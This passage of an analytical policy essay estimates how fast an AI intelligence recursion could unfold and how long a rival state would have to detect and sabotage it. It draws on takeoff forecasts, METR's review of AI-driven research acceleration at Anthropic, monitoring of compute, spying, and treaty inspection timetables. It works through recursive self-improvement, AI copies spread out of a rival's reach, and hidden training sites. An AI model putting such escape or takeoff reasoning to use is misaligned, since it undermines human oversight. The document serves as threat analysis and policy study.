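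With every quantity at its median, their formula implies that three years of recent AI progress would take about ten months. The doubling time shortens from 11 days to just under ten, then lengthens to about 25. Nearly all the speed in this case comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research, and the feedback loop adds little. A rival expecting progress to build gradually might instead see it jump and then continue at a fairly steady pace.

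Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months at about 40% and 10%. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

How long a takeoff lasts also depends on how much progress separates full automation from superintelligence. Using a comparison they call very rough, Davidson and Houlden guess that going from automated research to an AI researcher far better than any human would take about six years of progress at recent rates. Superintelligence in every field might take another four. If ten years of progress are needed, their results imply about a 20% chance of a takeoff within a year through software alone, and at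 most a 10% chance of one within four months. A takeoff of a few weeks would be even less likely. If only three years of progress are needed, the chance of a takeoff within a year could be as high as 60%.

The simulations also suggest that the largest takeoffs, which a rival would most want to stop, would probably be fast. Before rounding, ten years of progress happened within one year in 18% of the runs and within four months in 12%. So when ten years of progress happened within a year, it took four months or less about two thirds of the time.

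These estimates hold hardware fixed, though developers would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress faster. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or consider the legal risks. A company that did pause would slow its own takeoff, but fear of being sabotaged might give it a reason not to.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a somewhat faster takeoff. According to Davidson and Houlden, its median forecast is eight months from AI that matches the best human programmers to AI that is far better than any human at AI research, then five more months to superintelligence in every field, for a total of 13 months. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that progress would be faster than this.

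AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier forecast did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. This delays when a takeoff might begin but does not imply that it would last longer. The starting date is also very uncertain. METR warns in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that it could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one assumption in the group's model, which is whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. A government that expected a distant takeoff could therefore be wrong about the date, and the takeoff could still be fast.

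Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion driven by software would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Better software and more hardware have together recently produced about a tenfold gain each year, so such an explosion would add roughly one year's worth of progress. If they are right, the rest of the way to superintelligence would depend on new chips and data centres, and a takeoff would probably take years.

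But progress that slows down can still be dangerous. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After about ten months, software is around 30 times as efficient. They think this is perhaps comparable to a normal year's gain from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

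Forecasts of a takeoff in days mostly come from older work. Davidson and Houlden note that in 2014 Nick Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible, and that in 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed for anything from seconds to years. Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Newer forecasts use data from modern machine learning, which is better evidence about the systems companies are building.

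Still, the agreement among the newer forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources. Davidson and Houlden take one of their estimates of the initial speed-up from interviews for *AI 2027*, and both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same research by Epoch AI. If that shared evidence is misleading, several forecasts could be wrong in the same direction. Davidson and Houlden also describe their model as back-of-the-envelope and put little faith in its exact numbers. Their work suggests that a takeoff of days is unlikely, but a government could not safely rule one out when planning.

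### How fast AI is improving now

Recent measurements give some idea of how strong the feedback loop already is. The most direct is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

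Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

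METR tentatively thinks that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

A doubled pace is not yet a takeoff, because human researchers are still part of the work. Yet AI must already be helping them far more than the overall figure suggests. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace in three steps:

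1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the figure might be about ten.

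Cotra compares the result to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. These figures depend on simple assumptions, especially the equal weight given to labour and experiments, and Cotra thinks the number could plausibly be much higher or lower.

The estimate helps show how far today's research is from Davidson and Houlden's starting point. Even a tenfold increase in effective labour is far short of the 900-fold increase they start from. They also assume that AI replaces the researchers, whereas Cotra describes people working much faster with its help. A company could hand its research over to AI with less than a 900-fold increase, and the recursion would then begin sooner but move more slowly at first.

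What happens next depends on whether the pace keeps rising. The following figures assume that superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace and that progress is now twice as fast:

| What happens to the doubled pace | Time until superintelligence |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| It doubles every six months | 1.5 years |
| It doubles every three months | 1 year |

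Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks the evidence suggests that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

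This is a serious possibility, but METR's estimate compares only two periods. One increase in pace is not enough to tell whether the pace will double again in three months, in three years or not at all. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at choosing which research to pursue. Better measurements may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

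The times in the table run from today, so they include the period before a recursion begins. Faster progress during that period could make a takeoff start sooner but be less dramatic, because AI would already have found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model with a gradual build-up to full automation, and their main conclusions still held.

### When sabotage stops working

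The time available for effective sabotage can run out well before superintelligence arrives, for instance once the developer has copied its AI to many places. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company with enough hardware to train such a model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years. If an attack destroyed 90% of the hardware running a million copies, 100,000 would remain.

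Better software also makes a project harder to disable, because each doubling of efficiency lets a developer do the same work with half the hardware. In the r = 1.5 example, software doubles five times in the first ten months, after which about 3% of the original hardware could do as much research as all of it did at the start. Early on, a rival might cripple the project by disabling one large data centre, but ten months later it might have to find dozens of smaller sites. Destroying the largest ones would still slow the project by reducing the computing power available for experiments and training, but it might not stop it.

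A developer could also prepare its defences before a takeoff. Delaney notes that American AI development might continue through cyberattacks and missile strikes if it used hardened underground data centres or spread its training runs across many sites. Such defences would be slow and expensive to build, so how long a rival has to sabotage the project may depend as much on what the developer does beforehand as on the speed of the takeoff.

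The developer's AI could also end a rival's chance to sabotage the project. Delaney suggests that a country with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with an adversary's AI projects. The same abilities might let it find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, or disrupt the hackers trying to get in. This wouldn't necessarily require superintelligence, only AI good enough at cyber operations to beat the adversary's people and systems.

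Abecassis doubts that sabotage could completely stop a determined developer even early on, because companies watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. He points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the simulated crises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither, though he acknowledges that this is a small sample. If he is right, there may never be a time when sabotage could stop a project, and it would be more useful to ask how long each attack would delay one.

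A short delay during a takeoff could set the developer back a long way. If progress is ten times faster than before, losing one month means losing ten months of progress at the old rate. However, if the developer restores its systems and its AI survives, progress can resume at the same high speed. The rival would have to attack again, probably against better defences.

A rival's window for sabotage can be much shorter than the takeoff. *AI 2027* forecasts a takeoff of 13 months. Suppose a rival first notices it after three months, and the developer spreads copies of its AI beyond the rival's reach after eight, when the AI becomes far better than any human at AI research. The rival would then have only five months to act. If it saw clear signs before the takeoff began, it could have more than eight.

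Speed also affects how much a rival has to gain from sabotage. Delaney argues that a very fast takeoff would surprise the rival, while a very slow one might produce no decisive strategic advantage. This argument depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. In Delaney's view, no level of AI brings supremacy by itself, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States control.

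Suppose two countries have equally advanced AI, and one begins to improve its AI at ten times the old pace while the other continues as before. After two weeks the leader is about four months ahead, measured at the old pace. After six months it is four and a half years ahead. If the leader were only twice as fast, it would need four and a half years to build the same lead. During that time the other country could speed up its own research or steal the leader's models, and it might never fall far enough behind to justify an attack.

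A decision about sabotage is most likely to matter in a takeoff that lasts several months, because such a takeoff could create a very large lead and there might still be time to prevent it. In a two-week takeoff, a state that had not already prepared might be unable to act at all. In a takeoff that lasted many years, a state would have time for repeated checks and less reason to fear domination.

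## How soon could a rival see a takeoff under way?

The sooner a rival notices a takeoff, the more time it has to deliberate. An AI project needs buildings, electricity and chips, which take months or years to assemble and are hard to hide. It also needs algorithms, training methods and researchers, whether human or AI, and these leave few traces outside the company. In a takeoff driven by software, outsiders would see almost none of the change.

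### What the hardware gives away

Satellite images show a large data centre while it is still under construction. Analysts can estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment and electrical substations, then compare the result with chip sales and company accounts. People outside spy agencies can do this too, since the research group Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI data centres and chip sales. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the hardware for leading AI models costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that developers cannot easily put it underground.

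Spending can be visible too. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. A rival could learn from such figures which companies are able to attempt a takeoff and roughly how many AI researchers they could run. A secret state project would not publish its accounts, but it would still have to buy chips and power.

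A rival could not tell from these figures when a takeoff began. Anthropic's recent acceleration is a mild example. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so an observer who only counted chips could easily have missed it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

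In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes four problems for a state that tries to follow a rival's progress: the usual indicators mislead, progress comes in sudden spurts, developers spread their work over many places, and spying can itself provoke a conflict. More evidence on all four has appeared since.

### Misleading indicators

Arnold worries that states will rely too much on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model architectures or ways of learning from less data could matter as much. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their best models, and gave better algorithms as one reason. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief, a national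 security publication that Arnold quotes, took this as a sign that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research and had given no warning.

That conclusion may be too strong, because officials sometimes overlook analysts' warnings. But DeepSeek revealed its own progress by releasing the model. A project that aimed at superintelligence and feared sabotage would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

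In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided stronger evidence for Arnold's point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run.

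Outsiders had little to check their estimates against, because companies usually keep these figures from competitors. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov suggested in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the number might be 25,000. An intelligence service that made the same mistake could dismiss the right site because it was half the expected size. Nesov also notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations.

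### Sudden spurts

Kaplan's post offers some evidence on Arnold's fear that a breakthrough could come too fast for rivals to recognise. It included scores, reported by 机器之心, for three models Anthropic had built but not released. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (released) | June 2026 | 169.9 |
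| Fable 5.1 (released) | August 2026 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's best released model) | On sale by 4 December 2026 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's internal models passed Fable 5.2's score sometime between August and September, so anyone judging the company by its products in early December was roughly three months behind. In a takeoff ten times faster than today's progress, a rival with the same lag would miss about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

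Mowshowitz also explains that the trend shows a continuing acceleration once unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Some of the suddenness that Arnold fears may therefore come from how companies release their products, since an observer inside Anthropic would have seen a fairly steady climb over the same year.

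Even specialists watching from outside misjudged how much AI was speeding up progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated about twofold.

### Dispersed development and hidden projects

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and several more in allied countries. Many work at more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues expected dispersed development to become a problem only in the far future, when AI needs less computing power, and hoped that AI-assisted verification would help by then. Arnold objects that the tools for such verification do not exist yet.

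Kaplan's disclosure suggests the far future may be closer than expected. The LessWrong user backslashN calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter concludes that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed.

By a rough calculation, a hidden training site could be small. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in training, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. Then 25,000 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about 116 days while drawing 35 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres are that size, so satellite images alone would probably not reveal the site's purpose. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company now recommends regulating large developers' models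 from 10^25 operations. A run of that size would need 2,500 of these chips for the same 116 days.

But a takeoff would require much more than one training run. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the larger run would cost about $140 million, a small fraction of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spends in a quarter. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it.

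A state might therefore use a small hidden site to train a model from a recipe it already had, perhaps a stolen one. But to run fast recursive self-improvement in secret, it would also have to hide enough hardware to run the AI researchers and all their experiments. So the most dangerous projects will probably stay in large data centres that rivals already know about. But a building full of chips looks much the same from above whether the chips are serving customers or designing the next AI.

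### Spying that provokes

A spy could find out what the chips are doing, but Arnold warns that spying is risky. Botched missions nearly caused dangerous escalations during the Cold War. It is also unclear whether either side would tolerate the other's spying for the sake of stability, particularly since a state monitoring a rival's project could use what it learns to build its own.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how closely monitoring a rival overlaps with stealing from it. METR reports that Anthropic withheld much of the best evidence because, Anthropic said, it contained confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If that is right, some of the best evidence of a takeoff would also help a rival produce one. A spy who stole it to check whether Anthropic had crossed a red line would also be stealing information that could help the rival catch up, and Anthropic and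 the American government would have to assume that catching up was the purpose of the theft.

Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes them look less advanced than they are. Kaplan's post suggests one way to do this. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit their progress using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing the last stage of training, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

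Kaplan is thinking of companies that face a limit, but a state that feared sabotage could do the same. A spy might then copy the project's internal figures perfectly and still mislead their own government.

### What better access would reveal

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and judged that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

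The public version was also out of date when it appeared. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covered events only up to 15 July. METR published its review on 5 November, so the public waited 16 weeks for a fuller account of the situation in July, even though the company was cooperating.

A hostile state without spies would have learned only what the public did. It would probably have underestimated Anthropic's progress until November. After that, it would know that a company's published figures can be too low, but not how much to add to the next one, so it could still miss a real takeoff or raise a false alarm.

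A spy with access to the private report could have passed on the higher estimate more than two months before METR published. A state that stole the weights of an unreleased model could learn something METR did not, because METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Yet much doubt would remain. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied internal test scores and training data and talked to researchers who could explain them, but it still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team did not fully agree, and said that a speed-up of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. A spy might get the same files without anyone to explain them, so spying would probably shorten the delay more than it would reduce the doubt.

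### Calling the threshold

AI companies are gradually approaching Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, an intelligence recursion. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that it would be hard to tell when a company had crossed it.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning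 threshold by 15 July. Even though Anthropic wrote the rules and had all the data, informed people could still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

If AI's share of a company's research rises slowly, a small error in measuring the share causes a large error in estimating when it crosses a given threshold. Suppose the share is rising by two percentage points a month, and a rival's estimate of it could be five points too high or too low. The rival could then date the crossing only to within a five-month range. If the share were rising by ten points a month, the range would shrink to one month, but the rival would also have less time to act.

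Mowshowitz quotes a forecast that the researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to come near full automation by the end of that year. If he is right, analysts with the same evidence might reasonably disagree for about six months about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

Different measures of progress can also disagree. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Large-scale reinforcement learning made the later models much more capable without changing the loss. METR found the opposite mismatch since early 2026, with OpenAI's loss falling about four to ten times faster than before but no comparable acceleration on the index. A spy who obtained both measures in 2026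 would have seen signs of a dramatic change in only one of them.

A state also could not directly compare a rival's loss with its own. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would come much closer to what a state needs to know about a recursion, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power between uses. But a hostile state would have to trust the company's figures unless it could also get inspectors in.

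### Premature sabotage

According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature sabotage and escalation. Their paper came out soon after the MAIM proposal.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They argue that an escalation ladder, talks about red lines and verification would make mistakes less likely than in an unregulated race.

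They are right about the source of the danger, since a frightened government could sabotage a rival over a rumour without ever having heard of MAIM. But they want international norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's bid for superintelligence. If they did, leaders would face milder political consequences for acting on weak evidence, and premature sabotage could become more common.

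How soon a rival could see a takeoff therefore depends largely on which parts of the proposal states adopt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification. Under a minimal form, states would base their threats on whatever their spies could find out. Verification would give them better information, but it requires rivals to cooperate.

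### The case for early warning

A state can start watching a rival's AI projects before a takeoff begins. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology routinely. Developers need years to build the largest data centres, so a rival can work out well in advance which companies and sites matter most. It can also try to infiltrate them early. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", and Arnold, who doubts that states can observe each other well enough, agrees that it is very poor even at the largest Western ones.

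Early access would be especially useful because a series of observations is more reliable than a single alarming report. An agency that had followed a laboratory for two years would know how fast its models normally improved and how much of the research the laboratory's human staff still did. It could spot a lasting change more easily than an agency that had just gained access, and would be less likely to mistake one good model for a takeoff.

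A rival can see some of the trend without spies. Mowshowitz reports that published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in September 2026 to about 1.7, and then to about 1.9 in November. Part of that rise came from adding new models to the data, so research did not necessarily speed up by that much in a few weeks. But the rise gave any government following the estimates a public reason to investigate further.

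The United States may get less warning of a Chinese takeoff than China would get of an American one, and may be more likely to act on a guess. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories are less secure and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. Many of them release their models openly, which lets American analysts test the models directly, but they could stop at any time.

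Access could also get worse when it matters most. Arnold sees some signs that Western laboratories are tightening their security, and a company that had begun a recursion would have much more to hide. It might keep its best models for its own research, leaving outsiders without the products they use to judge its progress. A rival could then know for years that a takeoff was possible and roughly when to expect it, but be unable to tell in a particular month whether it had started. The early evidence would still give the rival time to prepare sabotage options and plan how to check an alarm.

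## How long do delays, votes and inspections take, and would they fit?

Nobody appears to have proposed a compulsory delay or vote before a state sabotages a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to keep MAIM stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making the escalation ladder clear to both sides, but they don't recommend a pause between the alarm and the order to attack. The closest proposal is a series of steps in a draft treaty on superintelligence, which its drafters hope states would complete before attacking. Any estimate of how long a compulsory delay or vote would take has to draw on that treaty and on older rules about weapons inspections and war.

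Some older treaties made states wait before going to war. In the years around 1914, the United States signed about thirty "cooling-off" treaties, in which each side promised not to fight until a commission had investigated their dispute, which could take a year. Members of the League of Nations promised to wait three months after an arbitrators' award or a report by the League's Council before going to war, and the Council had six months to write its report. Waiting nine months was tolerable in a border dispute because neither side was likely to become vastly stronger in the meantime, but during a takeoff one side could.

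### Inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can object to the accuser's boundary for the site, and the two sides can spend up to 72 hours at the site arguing about it. But the state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

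With the shortest notice, inspectors would be inside within five days. The inspection can last another 84 hours, and the final report is due within 30 days after that. The accuser could therefore wait more than five weeks for the final report, although a preliminary one would come much sooner.

A vote can stop the inspection but adds little or no time, because the council can decide while the inspectors are preparing to travel. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, gives a council of member states 12 hours to reject a request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Rejection requires three quarters of the council, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

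These are limits on paper, and nobody knows whether a powerful country would really open a sensitive site within five days. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) called a request for a challenge inspection "uncharted territory" because no state had made one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

The chemical rules would also work badly in a data centre. The inspected state can protect its secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples of air and soil, but in a data centre the computers are most of the evidence. The rules also let inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site, but someone could copy an AI model out over a network. Inspectors would still find the chips, which are much harder to move in five days, but they might not learn what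 the chips had been used for the week before.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a timetable for investigating suspected violations of an AI treaty. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban the largest training runs and place nearly all big clusters of AI chips under monitoring. A member that suspected a violation would first ask the accused state for an explanation. That state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer didn't satisfy the accuser, it could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the inspection being approved. During those 24 hours, officials could watch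 the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

If everyone acted without delay, inspectors could enter by the sixth day. But the treaty's council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision. These problems would matter less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run above a certain size before it began. At a hidden site, the accused state could veto the inspection, which could make the 24-hour rule useless.

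The treaty would also take time to set up. Members would have 120 days to gather their larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. If two countries signed it during a takeoff, almost four months could pass before inspectors had a full list of sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its goals for detecting diverted nuclear material roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. It aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and natural or low-enriched uranium within one year. Plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days to turn into weapon parts, so a state could finish them before the IAEA detected the diversion, even if the agency met its one-month goal.

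The IAEA can estimate how long each nuclear material would take to convert into weapon components. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, since estimates of a takeoff's length run from weeks to years. The IAEA's goals also cover only detection, and governments still need time to decide what to do once inspectors find that plutonium is missing.

### Votes

A vote can be quick. The US Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2002 resolution authorising war in Iraq passed nine days after it was introduced. But the first two votes followed attacks that everyone knew about, and the third came after months of public argument. A vote on secret evidence about a rival's software could take longer, unless legislators trusted the officials who briefed them.

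Allies can also vote quickly and leave the evidence until later. On 12 September 2001, NATO's members agreed that the previous day's attacks on the United States would trigger their mutual defence promise if they had come from abroad. Almost three weeks later, on 2 October, they confirmed that the attacks had come from abroad, after American officials had briefed them on the evidence.

The main American law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, does not generally require a president to wait for a vote before using force. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has approved or extended their use. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need it to leave safely. A missile strike on a data centre could be over before the 48-hour report is due. The law also has a fast-track procedure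 for approving the use of force, which gives Congress about 30 days.

Covert sabotage would take even less time to authorise. An American president must approve a covert action in writing, but in an emergency can do so up to 48 hours after making the decision. The president must also inform certain members of Congress, who do not vote on it. A compulsory vote before sabotage would therefore be new for the United States, and the existing deadlines are only a rough guide to how long a vote would take.

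### A time budget

The steps can be added up to see whether they would fit within the usable window. The figures in this budget are illustrative.

| Step | With an inspection demand and a vote | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 months | 3 months |
| Analysis | 1 month | 1 month |
| Inspection demand | 1 month | – |
| Vote | 0.5 months | – |
| Execution of the sabotage | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
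| **Total** | **6 months** | **4.5 months** |

Detection takes three months here because a sign can be visible for some time before anyone notices it or understands why it matters. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its products in early December 2026 were about three months behind. The inspection demand takes a month, which leaves time for the request, some argument, the visit and a preliminary report. The vote takes half a month, which is longer than Congress took in 2002 but shorter than the War Powers Resolution's fast track.

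The inspection and the vote change the outcome only if the window lasts between 4.5 and 6 months. A two-week window closes before the state has noticed anything, so skipping them does not help. If the window lasts three years, the state can take every step and still have two and a half years left.

The *AI 2027* example falls just outside this range. In it, a rival notices a takeoff after three months and has until the eighth month to stop it. If the first sign appeared at the start of the takeoff, the rival could demand an inspection, hold a vote and carry out its sabotage with two months to spare.

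Changing how long detection or analysis takes shifts the range but leaves it 1.5 months wide, because that is how long the inspection demand and the vote take together. METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's progress, even with the company's help. If a government's analysts took as long, the totals would rise to about 6 months without the demand and the vote and 7.5 months with them. If only the detection time changed, from three months to one, the totals would fall to 2.5 and 4 months.

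How much a six-week range matters depends on how long windows are likely to be. The next table uses the original budget and assumes that every window length up to some maximum is equally likely.

| Longest possible window | Chance that sabotage comes in time without the brakes | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 0% |
| 12 months | 63% | 50% |
| 36 months | 88% | 83% |

Delays, votes and inspections make the state lose about one in twenty of its chances to stop the takeoff if windows can last up to three years, one in five if the maximum is one year, and all of them if the maximum is six months.

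In the simplest case of the earlier calculation, a state 50% sure of the threat could accept up to a 25% chance of losing the window, so it should take both steps if windows last up to a year. A state 70% sure could accept only an 11% chance, so it should take both steps if windows last up to three years but not if they last up to one.

The time budgeted for execution is also optimistic for some kinds of sabotage. A missile can reach a data centre in less than a day, but Stuxnet took years to develop and place inside Iran's nuclear programme. A state with no prepared access to its rival's systems could be far too slow to sabotage them covertly, even without delays, votes or inspections.

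Besides taking time, a brake could warn the rival. The rival could learn from an inspection demand that someone suspects it, and from a public vote roughly when to expect sabotage. It could then search its networks for intruders, make extra copies of its models or move its most important work elsewhere. The budget is based on a window of fixed length, but a warned rival might close it early.

A month's warning could ruin a hacking operation that took years to prepare, because hackers depend on weaknesses that the target has not found. It would hinder a missile strike less, because a large data centre cannot move. A state that always demanded an inspection first might therefore lose its covert options and be left with a strike, which is more dangerous.

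### Would the rival let inspectors in?

The budget allows a month for an inspection demand, but the rival has to agree to the inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push it to agree, because a rival that knows its data centres are at risk has a reason to show that they only run ordinary services. The threatening state would then not have to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

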